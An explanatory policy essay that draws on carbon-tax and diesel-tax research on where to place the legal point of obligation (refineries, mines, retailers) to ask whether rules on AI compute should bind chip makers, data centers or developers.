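# Where to Place the Legal Duty: Upstream and Downstream Carbon Pricing as a Lesson for Controlling AI Compute

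## Carbon pricing, AI chips and the point of obligation

The point of obligation is the stage of a supply chain at which the law makes someone pay, report, hold a permit or obtain a license. A government that wants to charge for the carbon in a gallon of gasoline can bill either the refinery that made the gasoline or the driver who burns it. The carbon is the same either way, but there are far fewer refineries to bill. *U.S. Gasoline Prices* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) counts 132 refineries in the United States and more than 240 million gasoline vehicles.

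A government that wants some control over AI faces a similar choice with AI chips, the processors built for the large parallel calculations that AI models need. It could place a legal duty on the companies that make the chips, the data centers that house them or the developers who use them. Economists have studied this choice in detail for carbon, and governments have tried several of the options, so anyone writing a rule for chips can draw on that experience. Chips resemble fuel only in part, which limits how much the rule can copy from carbon pricing.

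### Carbon taxes and permits

A carbon tax is a charge on each ton of carbon dioxide. It follows the economist Arthur Pigou's 1920 argument that when an activity harms outsiders, the government should tax it by the amount of the harm. The carbon in a fuel determines how much carbon dioxide the fuel releases when it burns, so the government can tax carbon content instead of measuring emissions. According to *Carbon Pricing 101* (Hafstead, 2019), carbon makes up roughly 3/11 of the weight of carbon dioxide, so a tax of $1 per ton of carbon dioxide equals about $3.70 per ton of carbon.

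Under a permit system, usually called cap-and-trade, the government decides how many tons the covered firms may emit, issues that many permits, and auctions them or gives them away. Firms that run short buy from firms with permits to spare, and this trading sets the price. A tax fixes the price but leaves total emissions uncertain, while a cap does the reverse.

The World Bank's *Direct Carbon Pricing Covers Nearly One Third of Global Emissions* (2026) counts 87 carbon pricing policies, which cover just over 29 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions at an average price of nearly $21 a ton. Burning a gallon of gasoline releases roughly 9 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so that price equals about 19 cents a gallon, slightly more than the US federal gasoline tax of 18.4 cents.

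A carbon tax and a permit system both need a point of obligation, the place in the supply chain where someone must pay the tax or surrender permits. Metcalf and Weisbach, in *The Design of a Carbon Tax*, thought it likely that the United States would want the same point for either. They recommend collecting upstream, near the start of the chain, where a few thousand taxpayers account for most of the country's emissions. The European Union's first permit system is downstream, so the power plants and factories that burn the fuel must hold the permits. A second system, for road transport, buildings and small industry, becomes fully operational in 2028 and puts the duty on fuel suppliers, as the European Commission's *About the ETS2* explains. According to the German Environment Agency, the duty was placed upstream in the second system because drivers and households are too numerous to regulate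 one by one.

### From the well to the tailpipe

Gasoline begins as crude oil, which producers pump, store and ship to a refinery. The refinery splits the crude into gasoline components, diesel, jet fuel and other products. Gasoline makes up a little under half of US refinery output. Pipelines and other carriers take the components to regional terminals, where distributors blend in ethanol and additives. Tanker trucks carry the finished fuel to more than 120,000 retail sites, and drivers burn it. Federal law allows the existing gasoline tax to be charged when the fuel leaves the refinery or at later points.

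Where the tax is applied matters even between adjacent stages of this chain. Some of a barrel of crude becomes tar or asphalt, which nobody burns. A tax at the well would charge for that carbon too, and the government would have to refund it. At the refinery, as Metcalf and Weisbach point out, the government can set a separate rate for each product and exempt tar and asphalt.

Most natural gas comes out of the ground wet, so a processing plant removes the water vapor before the gas enters the pipeline network. Some gas is dry enough to skip this step, and a duty placed only on processors would miss it. Local distribution companies deliver gas to homes and businesses, although some large customers buy straight from the pipeline. Coal has the shortest chain of the three fuels. Mines sell it, and power plants burn nearly all of it.

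### Compute, training and inference

An AI model is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers by running huge amounts of text, images or other data through the model and adjusting the weights along the way. A training run is the whole computation that produces one model. Inference is running the finished model on an input to generate an output.

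Both take compute, which means either the calculations chips perform or their capacity to perform them. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. Chip makers rate their products in operations per second, while regulators measure training runs in total operations. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a study of national competition over AI, calculates that a chip performing a quadrillion operations per second completes 86,400 quadrillion in a day. Ten thousand such chips, running without a break, would need about 116 days to reach 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). A hundred thousand would need under 12 days. A count of chips can therefore be used to estimate how fast their owner could compute, but not how much computing the owner has done or for what purpose.

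A single training run uses far more compute than a single chatbot answer, but chatbots give a great many answers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates from around 2021 in which Nvidia put inference at 80 to 90 percent of machine-learning work and Google put it at 60 percent of its own machine-learning energy use. The figures are old and disagree, but inference is the larger part in both. Developers have also learned to improve a model's answers by using more compute on each one, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls inference-time scaling.

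### From the chip design to the training run

The AI chain has more stages than the fuel chain. The table follows Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, but lists packaging as a separate stage.

| Stage | What happens there | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Draws up the circuits, usually without owning a factory | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom |
| Fab | Makes the chips on silicon wafers | TSMC, Samsung |
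| Packager | Joins pieces of silicon to stacks of memory and tests the result | TSMC |
| Server maker | Builds the chips into servers and racks | Supermicro, Dell, Hewlett Packard |
| Data center operator | Houses, powers and cools the servers, and often rents them out | Amazon, Microsoft, Google |
| Cloud customer | Rents computing time | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Training run | Ties up thousands of chips to produce one model | Any developer with enough chips |

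Packaging is the step that turns components into an AI chip. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* tracks the main components, including logic wafers and high-bandwidth memory. Fabs make the logic wafers, which supply the silicon that does the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacks of memory that sit beside the logic and feed it data. TSMC's packaging process, CoWoS, mounts the logic and the memory on a common base. A logic wafer that leaves the fab still needs memory and packaging before anyone can train a model with it.

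*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes the AI chip supply chain as a network, in which design software, factory equipment, materials and memory come from separate industries. Server assembly is especially hard to follow, according to Carpinelli and colleagues, because servers have thousands of components besides the chips and the work is spread over Asia, the United States and countries such as Mexico.

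One company can also operate at several stages. Google helps design its own chips, runs data centers and trains models in them, so a rule that applies to sales between stages would not apply when Google's developers use Google's data centers, because nothing is sold. Oil companies that own both wells and refineries pose a similar problem, which a tax on what leaves the refinery avoids.

The larger difference is that gasoline burns only once, while a chip, like an engine, works for years. Its owner can use it for training one month and inference the next, rent it to strangers, or sell it abroad.

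### Why governments look to compute

Interest in governing AI through compute goes back at least to a 2018 paper by Tim Hwang, and by October 2022 the United States was restricting sales of the most AI-relevant chips to China. In 2024, Sastry and 18 co-authors from OpenAI, universities and research institutes made the general case for this approach, arguing in part that a model's capabilities depend heavily on compute. The compute used to train notable models had been doubling about every six months and had grown 350-million-fold in 13 years, and developers kept paying for it because performance kept improving.

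Compute is also more practical to govern than data, algorithms and skilled people, which developers need too. Datasets and algorithms are easy to copy once they are published or leaked, and governments cannot ration talent without violating civil liberties. Compute comes from physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues identify four properties that make it governable.

AI compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, large for the time, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and the building that houses it needs permits and a grid connection. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can cut a user off, by unplugging it if necessary, and one user's occupying a chip keeps others from using it. The US government had no such means of cutting users off when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s, and it failed. Compute is quantifiable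 too, since inspectors can count chips and check their speed and memory on a specification sheet. Finally, few firms make the chips. TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number of fabs that inspectors would have to watch at fewer than 20.

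These properties hold to different degrees, and some could fade. An operator could hide a data center underground or inside another industrial site, and finding the building does not reveal what is running in it. Concentration depends partly on policy. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats it as an asset governments could lose, and urges them to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment so that fabs do not spread to more countries.

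In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) warn that better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for any given capability. They also note that AlphaFold 2, a specialized model that predicts protein structures, took about a hundredth of the compute of a model like GPT-4. A rule strict enough to cover a dangerous model that used so little compute would also cover many harmless ones. They also worry about leaks of private data and the power that compute controls would give to whoever runs them.

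### Pricing, capping and licensing

"Controlling compute" can mean at least three different things, and each asks something different of the point of obligation.

A government could put a price on AI use, which is the closest equivalent to a carbon tax and would suit harms that grow a little with every hour of use. Companies already meter this use. Carpinelli and colleagues describe how cloud companies bill for each hour on a chip, and AI developers bill businesses per million tokens (a token is roughly a word). A tax on the chip itself would be less precise, because heavily used chips would be taxed less per hour of use. A $1,000 tax comes to about 3 cents an hour on a chip that works 30,000 hours, but 33 cents an hour on one that works 3,000. Fuel taxes avoid this problem because almost everyone who buys gasoline burns it.

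A second aim is to limit the total amount of compute, and with it the pace of AI development. Heim and colleagues suggest a mild version, in which governments buy a large reserve of compute and release or withhold it. At the other extreme, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would move AI chips into monitored facilities and cover any set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. The treaty would cover chips wherever they are, because a limit on new production would leave every existing chip running. A carbon cap, by contrast, keeps limiting emissions each year because a firm uses up a permit on one ton and needs another for the next.

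The third aim is to stop or license particular training runs, on the theory that one model could be dangerous by itself. *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, which triggers extra duties. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Sastry and colleagues also discuss a more speculative scheme in which several parties would hold cryptographic keys to a large run and any of them could prevent it from starting. Such rules largely leave out inference, and *Beyond Training* (2026), which surveys the existing compute thresholds, finds none that attaches a duty to it.

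Carbon pricing has no counterpart to this third aim. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage regardless of its source, so a government can track total emissions without tracking who burned each gallon. Stopping a particular training run requires identifying it, which is hard to do from a chip factory. Epoch AI estimates that the logic silicon is made about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. The buyer may then rent the chip to one customer after another for years.

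## How economists choose where to charge for carbon

Because a ton of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, a government can collect a carbon charge from whoever is cheapest to supervise. Metcalf and Weisbach (2009) examined U.S. greenhouse gas emissions source by source and found that fewer than 3,000 collection points would cover about 80 percent of them. Coverage could reach nearly 90 percent at modest extra cost.

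### Counting the collection points

The 80 percent is the carbon dioxide from burning petroleum, coal and natural gas. For each fuel, Metcalf and Weisbach looked for a point between extraction and burning where a small number of companies handle almost all of it.

| Fuel | Share of US emissions, 2006 | Parties upstream | Parties downstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petroleum | 34% | 146 refineries | 247 million motor vehicles, plus other users |
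| Coal | 29% | 1,438 mines | 1,470 generating units, plus industrial users |
| Natural gas | 16% | 500 largest well operators, or 530 processors | Homes, businesses, factories and power plants |

The upstream parties total about 2,100, not counting importers. There are few places to monitor for imports. For example, natural gas could enter or leave the country at only 55 points.

For gas, it matters greatly whether one counts sites or firms. The country had almost 450,000 gas wells, but the 500 largest operators accounted for more than 93 percent of production. These operators already paid state taxes on the gas they extracted, so the states had records of it. A charge on processing plants would also cover the small operators' gas, except for dry gas that skips processing. Metcalf and Weisbach thought it sensible to charge either the operators or the processing plants.

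The remaining 20 percent of emissions comes from many smaller sources. Metcalf and Weisbach would keep adding them until the benefit of one more source no longer exceeds the cost of supervising it. The benefit is that each source adds cheap ways to cut emissions, so the country can reach the same total for less money. Cement and steel are easy to add because there are just 116 cement plants and 23 steel mills. The roughly 1,800 landfills that leak methane are also easy to add. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that a charge of $45 a ton could eliminate more than 80 percent of landfill emissions. For cattle, which also produce methane, Metcalf and Weisbach suggest a tax per head, with a lower rate for farmers who can prove that they use approved feed.

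Emissions from farm soil are much harder to charge for. The soil gives off nitrous oxide, which made up almost 4 percent of US emissions. The amount depends on the soil's texture, irrigation, plowing and many other factors, and nobody can measure it field by field. The government could tax fertilizer instead, but farmers might then switch to manure, which also releases nitrous oxide.

Metcalf and Weisbach judged that about half of the remaining 20 percent of emissions could be covered at reasonable cost, bringing the total to almost 90 percent. This part of their estimate is rougher than the rest because they had EPA figures for the cost of cutting emissions from each source, but no data on the cost of supervising those sources.

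Tsai (2026) counts even fewer upstream sites in *Accounting burden in carbon tax, cap and trade, CBAM*, a commentary for the Niskanen Center think tank. The total is roughly 1,200, made up of 132 refineries, 524 coal mines and about 510 gas processing plants. Charging for carbon at these sites would cover about 76 percent of US greenhouse gas emissions. Nearly all of the drop in the number of sites since 2009 comes from coal mines, which have fallen by more than 900. Tsai compares this with a permit system for large power plants and factories, which would cover about 41 percent of emissions and include at least 8,000 facilities, almost seven times as many.

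### Why the charge can sit so far from the tailpipe

Two principles make this possible, one physical and one economic.

Taxing fuel by its carbon content relies on the fact that a unit of fuel emits the same carbon wherever and whenever someone burns it. Each fuel needs its own rate because, for the same amount of heat, natural gas releases 54 kilograms of carbon dioxide, crude oil 74, and coal between 93 and 104, depending on its grade. The main exception is carbon that never reaches the air because it ends up in asphalt or plastics or is captured and stored underground. By Metcalf and Weisbach's figures, asphalt and other products kept about 240 million tons of carbon dioxide out of the air in 2006, roughly 4 percent of what the country released by burning fuel.

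Even systems that charge power plants and factories rely on this principle. Tsai notes that regulators generally estimate a plant's carbon dioxide from the fuel it burns but typically monitor sulfur dioxide continuously at the smokestack.

In economic theory, changing who sends a tax to the government does not change who bears its cost. Suppose gasoline sells for $3.00 a gallon and the government adds a tax of 20 cents. If the refinery owes the tax, it might raise its price to $3.15, so that drivers bear 15 cents of the tax and the refinery bears 5. If drivers owe the tax instead, they still won't pay more than $3.15 a gallon in total, so the pump price falls to $2.95, which is the same amount the refinery kept after tax in the first case.

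Economists have raised several doubts about this. One concerns electric utilities, whose prices state regulators often set. A regulator will usually let a utility recover what it pays for fuel, which includes any upstream carbon charge. A utility that received its carbon permits for free gives up the money it could have made by selling each permit it uses, but Metcalf and Weisbach think a regulator is very unlikely to let it bill customers for that. In this case the choice of who pays does affect the final price, which is a reason to collect upstream.

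*Upstream versus Downstream Implementation of Climate Policy* (Mansur, 2012) points to evidence that a carbon charge may change more behavior when it is imposed upstream and so included in the shelf price. Some people argue the opposite, that a tax close to the driver will change more behavior because the driver notices it. But the paper cites a study of US alcohol sales from 1970 to 2003, which found that people cut back more in response to taxes already in the shelf price than to taxes added at the register.

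Another worry is that companies with market power will mark up the charge repeatedly as it moves down the chain. Mansur considers a monopolist that sells to a second monopolist, which sells to the public. The charges on the two firms appear only as a sum in the equation that determines the final price, so shifting the charge from one firm to the other does not affect that price. This holds as long as neither firm can change how much carbon escapes from each unit of fuel.

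The principle also assumes that everybody pays what they owe, which was not a safe assumption for American diesel taxes.

### Coal, where going upstream saves almost nothing

The case for charging upstream looks very strong for oil refineries, but not for coal. In 2009 there were 1,438 coal mines and 1,470 coal-fired generating units, a difference of about 2 percent. Many power plants have several units, so a count of plants would have been lower than the count of mines.

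Metcalf and Weisbach conceded that taxing coal at power plants would be no harder than taxing it at mines and would cover only slightly less of it, since the plants burned almost 93 percent of coal. They still preferred to tax the mines, for three reasons. Mines release methane, so they would be paying the tax anyway. Taxing power plants would require a separate tax on industrial users of coal. Some plants also burn more than one fuel, which makes their tax harder to calculate.

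Since then, the balance has reversed, and the United States now has more than two coal mines for every coal power plant. The National Mining Association's *U.S. Coal Production and Number of Mines by State and Coal Type* (2025), which uses federal data, lists 525 mines for 2024. The federal Energy Information Administration's *How many power plants are in the United States?* lists only 219 coal power plants, with 462 generators, as of March 2026. Anyone who wanted to charge the fewest parties would therefore collect most of the coal charge downstream.

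### Mansur's rule

Economists consider more than the number of parties that would have to pay a carbon charge, because a charge in the wrong place can leave cheap emissions reductions undone. Mansur's chapter combines these considerations in a single formula.

The analysis starts with a firm that chooses how much to produce (q), how much carbon its fuel contains per unit of output (F), and what fraction of that carbon it releases (r). Its emissions are q × F × r. A firm that captures none of its carbon has an r of 1, and one that captures 90 percent has an r of 0.1.

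If the government charges a price τ for each ton emitted, the firm pays τ × q × F × r. It can reduce this bill by producing less, buying cleaner fuel or capturing carbon at the chimney, and it will do each of these until the next ton costs more to avoid than to pay for. Because every firm faces the same price, none will spend $100 to avoid a ton that another could avoid for $20.

If the government instead charges a price t for the carbon in the fuel, the bill is t × q × F, regardless of how much carbon leaves the chimney. Firms still have reason to produce less or switch fuel, but they gain nothing from end-of-pipe abatement, which means reducing harm at the place of use without using less of the input.

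A hypothetical power plant burns fuel that would release 100 tons of carbon dioxide. The charge is $50 a ton, and the plant could capture 90 of those tons for $30 each. If the charge falls on emissions, the plant spends $2,700 on capture and pays $500 for the 10 tons that escape, saving $1,800 compared with paying the full $5,000. If the charge falls on fuel, the plant owes $5,000 whether or not it captures the carbon, so capture would only add $2,700 to its costs.

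#### What scrubbers did that a coal charge would not have rewarded

A similar choice arose with acid rain. Coal contains sulfur, which leaves the chimney as sulfur dioxide. A power plant can reduce these emissions by buying coal with less sulfur or by installing a scrubber, which strips the sulfur from the exhaust. In 1990 Congress created a permit system that applied to what came out of the chimney, so both methods counted. Scrubbers are the principal means of controlling sulfur dioxide from coal-fired units, according to EPA's *ARP and CSAPR SO2 Program Controls and Monitoring* (2024). Mansur argues that if Congress had put the charge on the sulfur in coal, power plants would have had a reason to switch to lower-sulfur coal but none to install scrubbers, and the policy might have been quite costly.

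It is hard to say how costly a charge on coal would have been, because switching to low-sulfur coal turned out to be cheap. *Sulfur Dioxide Control* (2000) found that at plants using low-sulfur coal to comply, falling coal prices and better technology had cut the marginal cost of reducing emissions by more than half since 1985. A charge on the coal would have rewarded plants for using these cheaper methods, but not for installing scrubbers. The same study estimated that trading could eventually save $700 million to $800 million a year compared with a uniform emission standard, and twice that compared with forcing plants to install scrubbers. A scrubber mandate would have given plants no reason to switch to the cheaper option of low-sulfur coal.

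A charge on AI chips would have the same gap. A developer who spent heavily on blocking dangerous requests would pay as much per chip as one who spent nothing.

#### Building up the formula

The first term in Mansur's formula is the extra cost of forgoing this kind of abatement. Suppose the government wants to cut 100 tons of pollution, and the cheapest way is to cut 60 tons by changing fuel and the other 40 with scrubbers, at an average of $30 a ton for the scrubbers. Under a charge on fuel, firms have to cut those 40 tons by buying even cleaner and more expensive fuel, at an average of, say, $70 a ton. The extra cost is 40 × ($70 − $30), or $1,600.

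This term is zero when the charge falls on the stage that pollutes. Mansur expects it to grow as the charge moves away from that stage in either direction. For example, a charge on electricity retailers, which are downstream of the power plant, would give the plant less reason to clean up its chimney emissions than a charge on the plant itself would.

The second term is the cost of supervision, which is the number of parties at a stage multiplied by the cost of supervising each one. For simplicity, Mansur assumes that a fuel supplier costs as much to supervise as a polluter. So when suppliers outnumber polluters, the government should charge the polluters, since that is cheaper to run and rewards every kind of abatement. This case was somewhat unusual in 2012, but it now describes American coal power, leaving aside methane and industrial users.

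The third term is leakage, the increase in emissions that a rule causes outside its reach. When a charge raises the price of a product, customers turn to suppliers who don't pay the charge, often abroad. Mansur calculates the damage by multiplying those suppliers' extra output by their emissions per unit and by the carbon price, assuming that the price equals the damage from each ton. If foreign refineries sold an extra million gallons of gasoline, at about 9 kilograms of carbon dioxide a gallon and $50 a ton, the damage would be about $450,000. All else equal, the charge belongs at the stage where unregulated suppliers are least able to expand.

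Mansur describes a related trick called reshuffling. If the law makes electricity retailers account for the emissions from the power they buy, generators can sell their clean power to the regulated retailers and their dirty power to everyone else, which improves the retailers' records without changing how the power plants run.

The last term is the expected loss from credits, which a government may offer to firms downstream so that an upstream charge does not ignore their abatement, and which sometimes pay for reductions that never happened. Putting it all together, the government should choose the stage with the lowest total of:

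**forgone abatement + (number of parties × supervision cost per party) + leakage damage + expected losses from credits**

### The rule applied to gasoline

Mansur gives the number of parties at four stages of the US gasoline chain. The supervision costs below assume $1,000 per party per year, a figure chosen only to make the arithmetic easy.

| Stage | Parties | Yearly cost of supervision |
|---|---|---|
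| Refineries | 150 | $150,000 |
| Wholesale racks, where trucks load | 390 | $390,000 |
| Gas stations | 105,000 | $105 million |
| Vehicles | 244 million | $244 billion |

Collecting a carbon charge from each vehicle would cost the government far more than the charge would raise. A car that burns 500 gallons of fuel a year emits about 4.5 tons of carbon dioxide. At the world's average carbon price of nearly $21 a ton, its owner would owe about $95 a year, which the government would spend $1,000 to collect.

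A refinery takes far more work to inspect than a car, but supervising refineries could still cost less in total. If supervision cost $1 million a year for each refinery and $1 for each car, the total would be $150 million for the 150 refineries and $244 million for the 244 million cars.

Charging for carbon at the car would be better than charging at the refinery only if a refinery charge failed to reward some very valuable way of cutting emissions. A driver who drives less or buys a more efficient car uses less gasoline, and so pays less wherever the government collects the charge. The only method a refinery charge fails to reward is capturing carbon at the tailpipe, which *Vertical Targeting* (Mansur 2010) describes as prohibitively expensive with current technology. The first term is therefore close to zero at the refinery.

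Charging for carbon at the oil wells would be worse than charging at the refineries. More companies extract oil around the world than own American refineries, and at the time the United States produced only a third of the oil it used. A charge at the well would also give refineries no reason to turn more of their crude into asphalt.

The rule gives little basis for choosing between refineries and wholesale racks, because $240,000 a year is negligible in an industry of this size. Imports could easily matter more. About 12 percent of the gasoline Americans used was refined abroad, so a duty on US refineries needs a matching duty on importers.

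None of these answers is permanent, because supervision gets cheaper as technology improves. Mansur acknowledges that regulating 250 million vehicles may one day become feasible.

### Williams's reply

Williams (2012), in *Comment on "Upstream versus Downstream Implementation of Climate Policy"*, agreed with Mansur's framework but thought Mansur should have drawn a firmer conclusion. For pollution in general, any of the four terms in Mansur's formula might determine where to charge. For carbon, Williams argued, the term for forgone abatement is essentially zero, because carbon capture was not economically viable and seemed unlikely to become so soon. Charging upstream therefore has a substantial cost advantage, because it involves several orders of magnitude fewer parties to supervise.

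This is persuasive for gasoline but less so for coal, where the possible savings never reached orders of magnitude. Williams also lists leakage as a concern but doesn't work out which stage it favors for carbon, so his conclusion rests on two of the four terms.

He adds a political consideration that the formula leaves out. Legislators like to exempt powerful industries and sympathetic voters from environmental rules. The coal industry has often received lenient treatment, and older cars are often exempt from emission standards. These exemptions tend to be inefficient, and where the duty falls affects how easy they are to write. It is harder to exempt older cars from a rule for refineries than from a rule for vehicles, because refiners don't know which cars will burn their gasoline.

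A carbon pricing rule without exemptions may never pass. Metcalf and Weisbach suggest that the European Union may have applied its first permit system to power plants and factories partly to leave out transport, which already paid high fuel taxes. An upstream charge would have made that exclusion harder, so Europe accepted a system that cost more to run. Free permits for large polluters may also have helped win over opponents. Tsai similarly argues that carbon taxes affect so many groups that they can turn otherwise neutral ones into opponents. Upstream rules are probably harder to fill with exemptions, as Williams argues, but that helps only if a legislature is willing to pass a rule without them.

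### Has carbon capture changed the answer?

Williams said that viable carbon capture, or new technology that made downstream supervision much cheaper, would change his view. Capture has grown since 2012. The Global CCS Institute's *Global Status of CCS 2026* (2026) counts 113 commercial projects in operation at the end of July 2026, with the capacity to capture 68 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, and another 56 million tons of annual capacity under construction. The operating capacity is less than 0.2 percent of the 38.1 billion tons a year from fossil fuels that Carbon Brief's *Q&A* reports, and projects may capture less than their capacity.

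It also matters where the capture equipment is. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO 2023) found 15 capture facilities operating in the United States, most of them at plants that process natural gas or make ethanol or ammonia. A later count of 19, reported in E&E News' *Did Trump's assault on regs just knock out CCS?*, included only one at a power plant, Petra Nova in Texas. A charge on burning fuel would have missed much of the carbon at the other sites. At an ethanol plant it comes from fermenting corn, and at a gas processing plant it comes up the well with the gas.

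For fuel that people burn, carbon capture is still usually unprofitable. The IEA's *Policy and financing momentum sustain CCUS progress despite setbacks* (2026) reports that capture at American power plants and factories typically costs more than the federal tax credit of $85 a ton, and that these projects have suffered delays and cancellations. Metcalf and Weisbach had cited an estimate that capture would start to pay at around $30 a ton. At today's average carbon price, it would rarely pay even if governments charged for emissions at the chimney.

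Federal policy has also moved away from carbon capture, which very few American power plants use. On September 14, 2026, the EPA repealed most of its 2024 standards for power plants, including those that relied on capture at new gas plants running around the clock. EPA (2026), a fact sheet with a strongly partisan tone, says the technology is not available at the necessary scale and pace. The head of the Global CCS Institute, which supports the industry, says that proven technology exists but projects lack a sound business case.

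So Williams's premise still holds for nearly all the fuel that Americans burn, and there is hardly any doubt about gasoline. The case for charging upstream is weakest for coal power, where it no longer reduces the number of taxpayers. Capturing carbon is also far more plausible at a large chimney than at a tailpipe, so even a moderate fall in the cost of capture would favor charging the plants. Metcalf and Weisbach partly anticipated this. They noted that if many utilities began claiming credits for captured carbon, the government would have to deal with those utilities anyway, and the number of taxpayers might be similar under either approach.

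## What happened when fuel charges moved up the supply chain

American diesel taxes offer a good test of the principle that it doesn't matter which company sends a tax to the government. States charge the tax by the gallon but have collected it from different companies, and nearly every state that changed the collection point moved it closer to the refinery. In *Do the Laws of Tax Incidence Hold?*, Kopczuk, Marion and colleagues (2013) found that drivers ended up paying more of the tax, and that states that stopped collecting from gas stations taxed more gallons. The published version, *Does Tax-Collection Invariance Hold?* (Kopczuk, Marion and colleagues, 2016), reached the same conclusions.

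### Who collected the diesel tax

Diesel goes from the refinery to bulk terminals, which are large storage depots where companies called prime suppliers hold it. Distributors buy it there and deliver it to gas stations or to big users such as trucking companies. A state can collect its tax from the prime supplier, the distributor or the gas station.

In 1986, 37 states collected diesel tax from distributors and the others from retailers. Michigan became the first state to collect from prime suppliers in January 1993. By the end of 2006, 20 states did so, and only New Jersey and Oregon still collected from retailers. States changed their collection point 29 times over these two decades. Fifteen changes were from distributors to prime suppliers, eight from retailers to distributors, and five from retailers to prime suppliers. New Jersey made the only move downstream. The federal government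 moved its diesel tax upstream to distributors in 1988 and to prime suppliers in 1994.

Moving fuel charges up the supply chain was attractive because it left fewer companies to watch. The Internal Revenue Service listed 1,343 active terminals, while the country had more than 100,000 gas stations. A station could evade the tax by reporting fewer gallons than it sold. Distributors used a more elaborate method called a daisy chain, selling the fuel on paper through a series of dummy companies until the one that owed the tax disappeared without paying.

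Moving collection upstream also made some false claims easier. Diesel for heating homes, running factories or farming was exempt from the tax but chemically almost the same as diesel for trucks. A gas station could not plausibly claim to be selling heating fuel, but a distributor or prime supplier could. A distributor could also claim that fuel was leaving the state and then sell it to a local station. It was therefore unclear in advance which collection point would lose less revenue to evasion.

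### What happened to prices and revenue

Kopczuk and colleagues wanted to know the pass-through, the share of the tax that appears in the pump price. They took monthly diesel prices for the states with available data, subtracted the tax, and estimated an equation that in simplified form is:

**price before tax = a + b × tax + c × collection point + d × (tax × collection point) + other factors**

If b is zero, a station keeps the same amount per gallon after a tax increase, so drivers pay the whole increase. If b is −0.12, the station keeps 0.12 cents less for every extra cent of tax, so drivers pay 88 percent of the increase. The last coefficient, d, measures how the drivers' share changes when the state collects the tax from someone other than the retailer.

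The other factors include permanent differences between states and anything that affected every state in the same month, such as a jump in the price of crude oil. The equation also accounts for unemployment, taxes in neighboring states and the demand for heating oil in cold weather. A separate equation models the number of gallons each state taxed each year.

| Who sends in the tax | Rise in pump price after a 10-cent tax increase | Taxed gallons, compared with collecting from retailers |
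|---|---|---|
| Retailers | 8.8 cents | (baseline) |
| Distributors | 9.8 cents | about 6.7% more |
| Prime suppliers | 10.9 cents | about 8.2% more |

The 10.9 cents is more than the 10-cent tax increase, but the gap is small enough to be due to chance. The difference between retailers and distributors is only marginally significant, while the difference between retailers and prime suppliers is much clearer.

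A state that taxed a billion gallons at 20 cents each would raise about $13 million more a year by collecting the tax from distributors instead of retailers. Moving collection from distributors to prime suppliers had no detectable effect on the number of taxed gallons. Most of the extra revenue seems to have come from no longer relying on gas stations to remit the tax.

### Why evasion is the likely explanation

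Suppose gas stations owe the tax and hide 10 of every 100 gallons they sell. If all stations are equally good at cheating and new ones can open freely, competition forces them to pass the savings on to drivers. In the simplest version of Kopczuk and colleagues' model, a 10-cent tax increase then raises the pump price by only 9 cents. If prime suppliers instead owe the tax and pay it in full, it becomes part of the wholesale price. Stations can no longer avoid it, so the pump price rises by the full 10 cents.

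The data fit this account well. Higher pump prices should make people buy slightly less diesel, yet the number of taxed gallons rose when states stopped collecting the tax from retailers. The simplest explanation is that stations had been selling fuel without reporting it. The increase came in the year of the change. Afterward, these states taxed about as many gallons as states that had collected from distributors from the start, once Kopczuk and colleagues adjusted for lasting differences between states.

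A 10-cent tax increase also raised the wholesale price by 2.4 cents more where prime suppliers owed the tax than where retailers did. After Kopczuk and colleagues accounted for the wholesale price, almost no difference remained in pump prices. Any rival explanation would therefore have to involve something that changed wholesale prices. The effect remained after controlling for one such candidate, market power among wholesalers.

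However, states did not choose their collection points at random. Kopczuk and colleagues found few consistent differences between the states that changed and those that didn't, but they acknowledge that something unmeasured could have influenced both the choice and the result. For example, a state might have hired more auditors in the same year, and the estimated effect of the new collection point would then include the effect of the auditors' work.

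The size of the effect is also uncertain, much more so than its direction. The gap in pass-through between retailers and prime suppliers is 21 percentage points in the main estimate, 16 points when the equation allows pass-through to vary from year to year, and 64 points in data from 1994 to 2006 alone. In the states that moved from distributors to prime suppliers, pass-through rose by about 23 points, but this estimate is no longer statistically significant once the equation allows for a gradual trend.

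The study matters for carbon pricing because economists, including Metcalf, had largely assumed that the collection point would not affect prices. That holds only if companies at each stage are equally able to evade the tax. When they aren't, the collection point affects both prices and which companies survive. A higher tax collected from retailers helps the stations that are best at cheating and hurts the honest ones, so the cheats have a reason to lobby to keep the duty on retailers.

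### Red dye and the problem of exempt users

Collecting the tax from fewer companies did not stop evasion through exempt fuel. A company could buy untaxed heating oil and sell it to truckers as diesel. Starting in October 1993, terminals had to add red dye to untaxed fuel, so an inspector who found red diesel in a truck's tank knew that nobody had paid the tax. Reported sales of diesel for road use rose by 25 to 30 percent in the first month, and reported sales for untaxed uses fell correspondingly.

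This was far more than the 7 or 8 percent that states gained by moving the duty away from retailers, although the two figures are not strictly comparable. The dye worked because it stayed in the fuel all the way to the truck, where someone could check it. Even so, some evaders learned to remove the dye or hide its color, and others took fuel from terminals without adding dye.

The diesel study therefore supports only the conclusion that collecting from fewer companies reduced evasion of a charge on a uniform fuel. It did not test a rule that has to distinguish between users, as a rule meant to keep AI chips from particular buyers would. The history of the dye suggests that making this distinction is much harder from upstream.

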